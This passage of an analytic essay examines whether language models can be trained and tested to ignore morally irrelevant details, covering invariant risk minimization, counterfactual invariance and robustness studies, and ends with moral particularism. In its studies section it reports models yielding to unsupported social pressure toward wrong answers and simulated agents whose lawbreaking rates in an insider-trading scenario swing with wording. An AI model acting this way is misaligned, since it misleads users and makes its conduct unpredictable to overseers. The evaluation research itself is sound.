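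But people still choose the plain prompts, the changes and the filters. Without the filters, the method could make a model consistently unsafe. Similarly, if a model ignores harm and condemns Ana in the plain version of her case, consistency training will teach it to condemn her in every other wording.

A model can also give the same verdict on two prompts while processing them differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained the small Gemma 3 model on outputs, its activations on plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart. This fits the earlier distinction between a model that represents ethnicity and one whose verdict depends on it. If the requirement is about verdicts, training on outputs seems more direct.

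### Keeping what predicts equally well everywhere

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted to remove spurious features that nobody had identified beforehand. Their opening example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by relying on green pasture. Suppose pasture appears in 80 percent of the cow photographs from one country and 90 percent of those from another. The link between cows and pasture varies between countries, while cows' link to their shape stays the same. Developers usually shuffle such data together, which hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sets separate and call them environments.

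They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns each case into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. If *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average error in environment *e*, the objective is:

minimize Σ<sub>e</sub> *R*<sub>e</sub>(*w*∘Φ), subject to *w* minimizing *R*<sub>e</sub>(*w*∘Φ) in every environment *e*

The condition means that a different classifier on the same features would not lower the error in any environment. If pasture is a stronger sign of a cow in one country than in the other, the best weight for pasture differs between them. No single *w* is then best in both, so Φ has to leave pasture out.

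This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

Σ<sub>e</sub> [*R*<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ (d*R*<sub>e</sub>(*w*·Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the prediction and *w* is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

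A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues can be given a moral reading. Suppose people describe their conduct on a forum, where readers rate how wrong it was and post replies. *H* is the harm done, *Y* the rating and *A* the anger in the replies, all measured from an average of zero:

- *H* is random with variance *v*.
- *Y* = *H* + noise with variance *v*.
- *A* = *Y* + noise with variance 1.

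On one forum *v* is 10, and on another it is 20. The table gives the weights that best predict *Y* on each.

| Features used | Weights when *v* = 10 | Weights when *v* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 1 | 1 |
| Anger only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | harm 0.091, anger 0.909 | harm 0.048, anger 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses harm alone is the same on both forums. Yet ordinary training puts most of the weight on anger, because anger in the replies tracks the ratings closely. If both forums contribute equally, the trained model gives harm a weight of 1/16 and anger a weight of 15/16. Its average squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for harm alone. If a third forum had no replies, *A* would always be 0 there. For an act with a harm of 8, the ordinary model would predict a rating of 0.5, while the harm rule would predict 8.

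The penalty distinguishes the ordinary model from the harm rule without any data from the third forum. For the ordinary model, the derivative is 0.59 on the first forum and −0.59 on the second, so its predictions are slightly too extreme on one and not extreme enough on the other. For the harm rule, both derivatives are zero. But the harm rule makes much larger errors in training, so its combined loss is lower than the ordinary model's only when λ exceeds about 41. The only other linear rule with no penalty on either forum predicts 0 for everything, and its error is even larger.

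Arjovsky and colleagues also tested the method on sorting images of handwritten digits into low and high. They coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test. They flipped a quarter of the labels, which made colour a better guide than shape during training. Ordinary training reached 17.1 percent accuracy in the test and invariant risk minimization reached 66.9 percent, not far below the 73.0 percent of a network trained without colour.

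### How many environments does it take?

The forum example has two environments and one unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed larger numbers of each. In their model, stable features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship for unstable features changes. If everything is linear, the method finds the best rule based on stable features only when there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features, and there is a rule using only those features that has a lower training error than the best stable rule.

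This condition is hard to meet with moral data. Accounts from different societies vary in dialect, names, food, religion, law and much else, each of which adds at least one dimension. A developer with records from five societies would probably fall far short.

The result is worse for non-linear models, which include all modern networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimizes the penalized objective and agrees with the ideal predictor on nearly all training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model. If the unstable correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The construction does not prove that training will find this predictor, but nothing in the objective steers training away from it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version of the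 method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and then generalize worse than ordinary training.

Two of the four researchers who introduced invariant risk minimization later tested it against rival methods. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, each time holding out one environment for testing. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent, invariant risk minimization 66.0, and the best method 67.2. On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0 percent and invariant risk minimization 51.8. Invariant risk minimization regained its advantage, scoring 70.2 percent against 58.5, when the researchers used data from the test environment to choose settings such as λ, but a developer preparing for an unknown environment doesn't have such data.

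Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that another method could beat ordinary training. They point out that each method assumes a particular kind of invariance, which nobody can test in advance, so the best method depends on the problem. Their experiments also used only images. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) reinterpret the objective as a limit on how much the error varies with the classifier, and propose a different penalty that performed competitively on several benchmarks. A better penalty may help a model learn more from the environments it is trained on, but developers would still have to decide which environments to collect.

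### Why the right penalty depends on causes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model to ignore an irrelevant feature. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, and *X*(*z*) the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show, and penalize departures from them. The 

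patterns depend on how the data came about, so even a developer who can name the irrelevant feature may not know what to penalize.

Suppose *Z* is the dialect in which people describe an act. Of 100 accounts in one dialect, 60 are labeled "wrong", compared with 30 of 100 in another. This difference could have arisen in at least two ways.

In one, annotators read the accounts and labelled them. Speakers of both dialects behave equally well, but most accounts in the first dialect come from a website with harsher annotators. The website therefore influences both the dialect and the label. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model must then return "wrong" equally often for both dialects. Any model that does so disagrees with at least 30 of the 200 labels. This disagreement is desirable because some of those labels reflect the annotators' harshness.

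In the other history, the writers judged the act themselves before describing it, and their judgment shaped what they wrote. Among accounts with the same label, an invariant model must now return "wrong" equally often for both dialects. A model that matches all 200 labels meets this requirement exactly.

The two requirements are generally incompatible. Using the second penalty on data with the first history lets the model reproduce the harsh annotators' verdicts without being penalized. Using the first penalty on data with the second history forces the model to make at least 30 mistakes. The counts are identical in both histories, so the developer needs to know how people produced the labels. Algorithmic fairness researchers call the two requirements demographic parity and equalized odds, and have long argued over which is fairer.

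Meeting the right requirement doesn't guarantee invariance either, because the patterns concern groups of cases. A model can treat two dialects alike on average and still change its verdict on a particular account when someone rewrites it in the other dialect.

Taken literally, the definition can also prevent a model from accepting a valid excuse when discrimination caused the hardship. Suppose that, among the borrowers whose hardship excuses a missed repayment, group A suffers more hardship because employers discriminate against its members. A borrower from group A who lost her job might have kept it if she had belonged to group B. Her hardship is then an effect of her ethnicity, so a model that is counterfactually invariant to ethnicity cannot use it. The developer could avoid this by letting *Z* stand only for the words that reveal ethnicity, not for ethnicity and all its effects. Veitch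 and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in each application.

### Adversarial training on moral text

Researchers have tried a related method, domain-adversarial training, on moral language. It adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset a text came from, using the model's representation of the text. The model is trained to make this classifier fail, in the hope that the information left in the representation will be useful on any dataset.

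Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, applied it to BERT. The task was to recognize which moral foundations a text expresses, so the labels are not verdicts on anyone's conduct. They used tweets on several political topics, tweets about Covid, tweets by members of the US Congress, and passages from news articles. Simplified, the loss is:

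foundation loss + reconstruction loss − λ · dataset loss

The minus sign rewards the model when the second classifier guesses the dataset badly. The reconstruction loss keeps the representation close to BERT's original one, because a strong adversary can erase useful information. Guo and colleagues also gave rare foundations more weight in the foundation loss, and included unlabelled text from the test dataset in training.

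Averaged over the 28 combinations of training and test data they reported, the F1 score was 0.28 for ordinary BERT, 0.31 with the adversary and 0.37 when they also added the weighting. So only about a third of the improvement came from the adversary. The adversary helped most when the datasets were very different, raising the score from 0.14 to 0.21 for a model trained on news and tested on Congress. Even the full method scored no more than 0.21 on the news articles.

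This approach may bring only limited gains, because Covid tweets express care and harm far more often than the other sets do. A representation that records care accurately therefore also reveals which tweets are about Covid. To hide the dataset completely, the model would have to represent care less accurately. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection to matching features across environments, since a relevant feature may truly be more common in one of them. Guo and colleagues reduce this conflict by training without the adversary at first and by giving the foundation classifier each text's dataset label.

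*Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (2024) uses the same technique to transfer from social media posts to song lyrics. But adapting to the new kind of text may not always be necessary. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reports that a moral-foundations classifier generalized well to four other datasets, including short descriptions of wrongdoing and online debates, without further fine-tuning.

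### When the environments are cultures

The datasets of Guo and colleagues differ in topic and source, but the researchers describe their scope as English and American. They suggest treating each annotator as a separate environment in future work, but here they settled disagreements among the annotators of one large set by majority vote and discarded tweets without a majority. That removes the variation an invariance method would need. Arjovsky and colleagues mention using social groups as environments to make a model fairer. A developer could also use cultures or historical periods, hoping that whatever holds in all of them is morality rather than custom. The method would then keep what those cultures or periods have in common, which can go wrong in two ways.

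Suppose the training environments are three imaginary slave-owning societies, and the model learns how people in them judged broken promises. In all three, people condemned 90 percent of broken promises to free people but only 10 percent of those to enslaved people. In one society, a promise hardly counted unless the speaker swore an oath, while in the others the oath mattered less or not at all. An invariant learner drops the oath, a harmless custom, because its effect varies, but keeps the prejudice against enslaved people because the victim's status predicts the verdict equally well in all three societies.

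More data from the same societies would not help. Invariant risk minimization can retain spurious features along with the right ones, and *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a statistical filter to remove them. But a prejudice that everyone shares predicts their verdicts as reliably as a sound reason does, so it is hard to see how a filter based only on those verdicts could identify it.

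Adding a fourth society that condemns broken promises equally, whoever the victim is, solves the problem. The victim's status no longer has the same effect in every society, so the learner stops using it.

Now suppose the same four societies judge people who hurt animals. Only the fourth judges an act worse the more pain it causes the animal. If pain has a weight of 1 there and 0 in the other three, no single weight is best in all four, so the learner drops pain as well. The resulting model does not rate beating a dog for fun as wrong. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from each society would have given pain a weight of about a quarter, so requiring invariance makes the model worse.

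In both cases the fourth society is the only one to dissent, and the learner responds by deleting the feature on which the societies differ. This is right for slavery, where the dissenters reject a prejudice, and wrong for animals, where they recognize a reason that the others miss. The verdicts don't show which kind of dissent it is. The method is also biased toward removing features. Each new environment adds a condition that the model must meet, so adding societies can remove features but can't restore one that an earlier disagreement removed.

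A defender of the method could reply that many moral disagreements stem from different circumstances. People in a desert may condemn wasting water much more than people in a rainy country do. Waste then affects the verdict differently in the two places, but the harm it does to others may affect the verdict in the same way. A representation that captures this harm would meet the condition, and the learner would have found a more general principle than either society's rule about water. Similarly, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that an apple and a planet obey the same law of gravitation once physicists describe them with the right variables.

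Some of the disagreement about animals could be of this kind. If the first three societies believe that dogs feel no pain, all four may condemn causing pain to anything they believe can feel it. The learner could discover this if the data included people's beliefs about dogs, which moral datasets rarely do. But if people in the first three societies know that the dog is suffering and think it doesn't matter, they disagree with the fourth about what is relevant, and the developer has to decide who is right.

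## Do current models ignore morally irrelevant details?

People disagree about whether a dog's pain matters morally, but hardly anyone thinks the day of the week affects how wrong deceit is. Researchers can use such uncontroversial details to test deployed models, regardless of how developers trained them.

Haas and colleagues explain the reason for such tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the university where one of them teaches, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if those outputs also rest on morally relevant considerations. The discriminatory function in the promise example performed perfectly on the eight labelled cases but was not competent, because it relied on the asker's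 ethnicity in other cases.

A single verdict isn't enough to tell which details a model responded to. If a model excuses Ana for keeping the keys, it may have responded to the danger, to the word "drunk", or to a similar story in its training data. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend varying the details in test questions, including both morally relevant and irrelevant ones. A competent model changes its verdict only when the relevant details change. This is a fairly modest sense of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a stronger sense would require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current models lack this stronger competence.

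### How stable are verdicts?

The largest of these tests uses disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) collected 2,939 disputes and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B gave 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Each model also judged each original dispute three times, and its most common verdict served as the reference.

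The three small edits (removing a sentence, changing a detail such as the weather, and adding an irrelevant sentence) flipped 7.5 percent of the verdicts. But the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of the disputes even without an edit, so most of the flips from these edits were probably random variation.

Two other edits changed the narration. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", and the other retold the dispute in the third person. These edits flipped 24.3 percent of the verdicts. In 37.9 percent of the disputes, the verdict withstood the small edits but flipped when the narration changed, so it would have looked stable in a test that used only small edits.

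Flips were more common in disputes where a model's answer already varied between runs, and most common in disputes where the model blamed no one.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict. On 1,200 disputes, they asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to a separate system message, or gave no instructions. The two versions with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time, and all three matched in 35.7 percent of cases. They conclude that how they asked mattered more than any edit to the disputes.

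That comparison is imperfect. The 1,200 disputes were chosen to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which probably made fragile verdicts more common than in the full set. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into the five categories. When two people sorted 100 of these answers, they agreed on only 66 percent, so some of the mismatches may be sorting errors. Still, the 67.6 percent figure does not depend on any sorting. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* similarly reports that subtle changes to the labels in a prompt altered the conclusions one would draw about a model's moral preferences.

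Longer distractions can have larger effects, at least on small models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated story before each moral question, such as one about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They took the idea from experiments suggesting that people become more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

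In one set of questions, one option clearly followed a basic moral rule, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. An unpleasant story lowered, by more than 30 percentage points on average, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that option. Less than half of this drop came from the unpleasantness, because the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most somewhat over 10 points in any model. Neutral stories must therefore have lowered Llama's probability a lot too. Pleasant stories also lowered it, which suggests that any long irrelevant passage has this effect on the model.

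The mood of the story mattered more for Qwen3 4B. When asked about everyday actions, it was over 20 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" after an unpleasant story than with no story, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral one. The stories averaged 941 characters and the questions 57, so most of the text it received was irrelevant. On disputes from Reddit, which averaged 2,158 characters, unpleasant stories raised the share of "everyone is at fault" verdicts by at most about 7 points.

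The stories affected GPT-4.1 less. They had no statistically significant effect on its judgments of everyday actions or Reddit disputes, although unpleasant stories still led it to follow moral rules less often than the other stories did. The 30-point shift is therefore a poor guide to how larger models behave.

### How stable are actions?

Larger models can also be unstable when they have to act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated workplaces. In one, the agent monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. In another, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down as too expensive. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about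 its data policies, and the agent must either answer directly or just send a link.

The researchers wrote 25 versions of each scenario, combining five wordings with five levels of seriousness, and ran each version 100 times per model. In the most extreme result, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Chance cannot explain this, because the standard error of a rate based on 100 runs is at most 5 points.

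This is the largest shift among 135 sets of five wordings (nine models, three scenarios and five levels), so most shifts may have been much smaller. But no model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Libert and colleagues also report that rewording an insider trading scenario changed a model's rate of lawbreaking by up to 88.7 points.

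In the extreme case, the model almost never took the action under one wording and almost always took it under another, so a developer who tested either wording alone would have seen a very consistent agent. Both options in each scenario are morally defensible, and indecision could explain a shift from 45 to 55 percent, but it doesn't easily explain one this large.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. This seems too strong, because an agent can be coherent in some situations and not in others, and developers can still try to align it where it is coherent. The result does show that developers can predict little about how an agent will behave with one wording by testing it with another.

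### Can models find the relevant features?

A model has to notice morally relevant details before it can weigh them, and most tests make this easy. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios that highlight the relevant features. Ana's case is similar, since it mentions little besides a promise, a car and a drunk friend.

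*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' answers with those of members of the public. Participants listed the relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons and reached a judgment, and several hundred raters compared the answers in pairs. On 12 published cases, the raters thought four of the six models identified relevant features better than the human respondents did.

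The researchers then prepared 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the human respondents, while the other three models did not differ significantly from them. The results, reported as log odds, imply that raters would prefer Claude's list to the human one in about 41 percent of comparisons, Gemini's in 45 percent and DeepSeek's in 47 percent. Claude's figure for the published cases was 53 percent.

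These differences are modest, and the comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The new cases also differed from the published ones in other ways, for example because the models could not have seen them in training, so irrelevant detail may explain only part of the decline. And the raters did not think professional philosophers identified relevant features better than the public did, which might mean that the raters were not good at recognizing better answers.

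A later study by an overlapping team better isolates the effect of irrelevant detail. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases on topics from personal relationships to institutions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each case. The models saw each case on its own, with irrelevant details added, after one of the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used, or after an unrelated chat.

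The researchers turned each feature into a set of numbers that represents its meaning. They matched each feature to the most similar one in the list for the other version of the case, then averaged these similarities. Identical features would score 1. To find out what a low score looks like, they compared lists for unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86 with and without distractions, and every model stayed well above its floor. But the number of features they listed changed significantly in most conditions. The researchers interpret this as a change in format and level of detail, with the moral content staying much the same.

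### Stable lists and unstable verdicts

These results can all be true, partly because a list of features leaves out how much each one counts. Suppose a model gives Ana's promise a weight of 2 towards "wrong" and the danger a weight of 2.1 towards "not wrong", so its verdict is "not wrong". If a new wording reduces the weight of the danger to 1.9, the verdict changes to "wrong", but the model could list the same two features both times. Such small differences in weight would also explain why verdicts flipped most often in disputes where the models were already inconsistent.

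Other factors also influence how a model acts. An agent at the chemical plant may recognize that the leak threatens people and still wait because it gives more weight to its instructions. The agent also isn't asked to list what matters, and being asked could itself help a model ignore distractions. The eight models in MORPH-1K were asked this, with their reasoning effort set to high. They were also newer than most of the models in the other studies of lists and verdicts, which may explain part of the difference.

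The similarity score could also miss serious changes. Suppose a model lists eight features of Ana's case, and each has a match in the original list with a similarity of 0.85. After an irrelevant edit, it replaces one of them with Ben's ethnicity, whose best match scores only 0.6. The model now counts ethnicity as morally relevant, but the average only falls from 0.85 to 0.82, which is still well above the floor and within the range that the researchers interpret as stable.

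Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to register some moral shifts. To check this, they tested a model with only half a billion parameters, and several of its scores fell to about the floor or below. The measure can therefore detect a general breakdown, but a single bad feature in an otherwise sensible list is much harder to detect. A more direct test would ask the same model to list features, give a verdict and act on the same cases, but none of these studies did that.

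### Who decides that a change is irrelevant?

A flipped verdict is only a mistake if the edit really made no moral difference. The studies checked this in different ways.

| Study | Changes it treats as irrelevant | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Small edits and changes of narration | Two reviewers read 100 edited disputes |
| Shaw and colleagues | Unrelated stories | The researchers removed unsuitable stories by hand |
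| Libert and colleagues | Complete rewordings | The researchers wrote them to keep all relevant facts and numbers the same |
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Irrelevant details in new cases | An independent moral philosopher chose 12 of 30 cases edited by GPT-4o |
| Kilov and colleagues, MORPH-1K | Details, stories and chats | A word list screened the added details, and two experts checked 30 cases |

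The reviewers of the Reddit disputes agreed that all 100 edits they checked preserved the core conflict, but there were about 32,000 edited disputes. A sample of 100 with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent, which would matter because the small edits flipped only 7.5 percent of verdicts. For MORPH-1K, the two experts agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Even if they had approved all 30 edits they reviewed, up to about 10 percent of the rest could be faulty.

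The word list can't make up for this, because it accepts any added detail that lowers the ratio of moral to non-moral words. Adding "Ben's sister will do the driving" to Ana's case would probably lower that ratio, since none of those words is particularly moral, but it could also remove her excuse.

Shaw and colleagues used their own moral judgment to decide which stories were irrelevant. They removed stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse someone from their usual duties. When the moral question was about what to do, they also put the word "later" between the story and the question to make the story even less relevant. Most people would agree that a bad smell does not excuse leaving an injured person in the road, so the judgments behind this test are fairly safe.

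Some edits to the Reddit disputes may have changed morally relevant details. Besides making small edits and changing the narration, van Nuenen and Sachdeva added remarks meant to sway the verdict. When the narrator admitted to having reacted the same way before, the models blamed them more. The researchers present this as evidence that verdicts are easy to manipulate. But a history of overreacting can be a good reason to blame someone more, so some of these changes in verdict may be correct.

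The narrator's point of view is the hardest case. If Ana tells the story, "Ben was drunk" is a claim by someone with an interest in the verdict, whereas readers normally take it as fact from a third-person narrator. A sensible judge could excuse Ana in the third-person version but ask for more information when she tells the story herself. So even if the two reviewers are right that both versions describe the same conflict, a model could be right to judge them differently, because it has different evidence about what happened.

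This does not justify every flip. In the edited first-person version, the same person still tells the story, so the narrator is no more or less reliable. The 24.3 percent figure combines this version with the third-person one. If the first-person version caused just as many flips, doubts about the narrator could not explain those flips. Researchers could also tell the model that every stated fact is true and that nothing important is missing, and then changing the narrator should not change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also worry that people who are better at presenting their side may get more favorable verdicts.

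Rewording an agent's instructions can cause a similar problem. "You must wait for legal review" is stricter than "you should wait for legal review", although a writer might treat them as equivalent. Libert and colleagues tried to keep everything relevant the same, but an independent reader would be better placed to notice such a difference.

### Do models change their verdicts when they should?

Neither invariance tests nor a consistency loss can detect a model that condemns everyone. Researchers therefore also need to measure sensitivity, which is how often the model changes its verdict after an edit that should change it. Suppose a model ignores the case and says "wrong" at random with probability *p*. After any edit, it changes its verdict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If it says "wrong" 4 percent of the time, it will change its verdict after fewer than 8 percent of irrelevant edits,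 which is about the same as the rate for small edits to the Reddit disputes.

The two probabilities always add up to 1. So if we add a model's stability under irrelevant edits to its sensitivity to relevant ones, a model that ignores the case scores 1 and a perfect model scores 2. The Moral Stories classifier that Fitzgerald tested would score about 1.5, with 1 for stability under swapped names and genders and about 0.5 for sensitivity.

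Libert and colleagues built sensitivity into their test of agents, which has four parts:

- Stability: rewording the scenario should not change how often the agent acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the agent's rate of acting may rise or fall, but should not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent should not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the agent should choose it.

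An agent that always waits would pass the first three tests, even if the spill would poison a school. It would fail the fourth when the manager gives permission to intervene, but pass when intervening turns out to be unnecessary. Libert and colleagues combine the four scores with a geometric mean. If the fourth score were the share of clear cases in which the agent chose well, this agent could get 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, for an overall score of 0.84. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the combined one.

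In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how sensitive models are to other people's opinions. They asked nine models moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark and factual questions from two other datasets, then repeated the questions with a claim, given without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. Across 972,000 responses, they compared how often models switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the claim (the beneficial rate) with how often they switched from right to wrong (the harmful rate). The ratio of the two averaged 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral ones. The researchers conclude that, on moral questions, models follow pressure toward right and wrong answers almost equally.

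A simpler explanation for the moral result is that the models' first answers were close to chance. Before any pressure, they answered 50.3 percent of the moral questions correctly, and guessing would get 50. Both rates measure how often a model gives in to a claim that contradicts its first answer, and only the benchmark's label determines whether giving in counts as a correction or a mistake. If the labels are unrelated to the model's answers, they split the questions effectively at random, so the ratio will be about 1 however sensibly the model responds to pressure. Kim and Flanigan argue that models lack a stable reference point for moral questions, but the pattern of accuracy across models suggests a problem with the questions or their format. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest moral accuracy at 53.4 percent, while GPT-4o got 48.6 percent.

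Their attempts to reduce the effect illustrate the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity. Telling the models to judge independently of what others think lowered the harmful rate on moral questions from 37.1 to 16.3 percent, but it also lowered the beneficial rate from 36.8 to 17.2 percent. Asking the models to reason first raised both rates to about 51 percent. Kim and Flanigan suggest training on contrasting cases, where the model should accept or reject the same kind of claim depending on its content. Consistency training alone would reward a model for resisting all such claims.

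## Can a feature be morally irrelevant in every case?

Training a model to ignore a detail everywhere is safe only if the detail never matters. Other people's opinions sometimes do, because an expert's warning about a drug can change what a doctor ought to prescribe. Ethnicity looks much safer to ignore. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether any feature plays the same role in every case. Generalists think morality is best understood through principles, and particularists deny this.

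### Reasons and what they depend on

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends holism about reasons in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He distinguishes features that count for or against an act from features that affect whether, or how strongly, other features count. The table's examples come from a Harvard course handout on Dancy, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), and from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

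| Role | What the feature does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Counts for or against an act | You promised to do something, which counts in favour of doing it. |
| Enabler | Allows another feature to be a reason | The audience will enjoy a joke, so its being funny counts in favour of telling it. |
| Disabler | Stops another feature from being a reason | You made the promise under duress, so it gives you no reason to keep it. |
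| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | Nobody else is around, so a person's need for help gives you a stronger reason to help. |

A disabled reason differs from an outweighed one, even when the verdict is "not wrong" in both cases. When Ana keeps her car keys because Ben is drunk, her promise to lend him the car is outweighed, but it probably still counts for something, and she may owe him an apology or a taxi fare. If Ben had threatened her to get the promise, it would be disabled, and she would owe him nothing.

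Dancy also thinks that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but when Little Joe squashes worms for fun, Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure counts against it. A hedonistic utilitarian would deny this and say that we are really judging Joe's character.

Another reply to Dancy includes the condition in the reason itself. On this view, Ana's full reason to hand over the car was that she had promised freely, and having promised freely is always a reason to keep a promise. This dispute is about how to describe reasons, and it makes little difference to a moral classifier. Both sides agree that a threat can change whether someone has to keep a promise, so a function that ignores threats is wrong on either view.

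### Making any feature matter

Holism implies that a feature that is a reason in one case could fail to be a reason in another, but this is compatible with some features never being reasons. Dancy allows that some reasons could always count the same way, though he thinks this would be due to their particular content and not to their being reasons. A feature could likewise be irrelevant in every case because of what it is.

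But promises provide a simple recipe for making almost any feature matter. Suppose Ana promises to lend Ben her car if he asks on a Tuesday. If he asks on a Tuesday and she refuses, she wrongs him, but if he asks on a Wednesday, she does not. We could replace the day of the week with the colour of Ben's shoes or the number of letters in his name. The argument works like this:

1. For almost any feature, someone can make a promise that applies only when the feature is present.
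2. Whether that person breaks the promise by refusing then depends on the feature.
3. The correct function therefore gives different verdicts on some cases with the feature and matching cases without it.
4. A rule that the feature never affects the verdict excludes every function that does this, including the correct one.

In the promise example, declaring ethnicity irrelevant did no harm only because none of the five features could represent a promise of this kind.

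The day of the week matters to Ana and Ben only because it determines whether her promise applies. The handout calls a reason like this derivative, because the feature matters only by giving rise to another feature, which is the basic reason. A weaker invariance would be that the day of the week never matters in itself, so it makes no difference once we hold fixed everything it could matter through. The recipe does not count against this weaker invariance, but anyone who uses the invariance has to know what to hold fixed, as the developer did with hardship and ethnicity.

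### What a pair of cases can show

Philosophers often try to establish that a feature is irrelevant by comparing two cases. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes a famous attempt by James Rachels. A man sets out to drown his cousin. In one version he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and watches him die. Neither version seems morally worse. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. In general terms, the argument is:

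1. Two cases differ only in feature F.
2. Neither is morally worse than the other.
3. So F makes no difference in this pair.
4. If F makes no difference in one pair, it makes none in any other.
5. So F never makes a difference.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argues against this kind of reasoning. According to Brown, Kagan thinks it covertly assumes that value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. One pair is enough to measure what a feature adds if every feature adds a fixed amount, but step 4 fails if features interact.

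Self-defence is a good test. Suppose an attacker is running at you with a knife, and there is a pit between you. You could push him in or just fail to warn him, and both seem permissible. If an innocent jogger is running towards the pit, failing to warn her is bad, but pushing her in is much worse. One formula that fits these judgments is:

wrongness = *I* × (1 + 2*K*)

Here *I* is 1 if the victim is innocent and 0 if the victim is the attacker, and *K* is 1 for pushing and 0 for staying silent. The score for the attacker is 0 either way, while the score for the jogger is 1 for staying silent and 3 for pushing. A researcher who looked only at attackers would conclude that pushing is no worse than staying silent.

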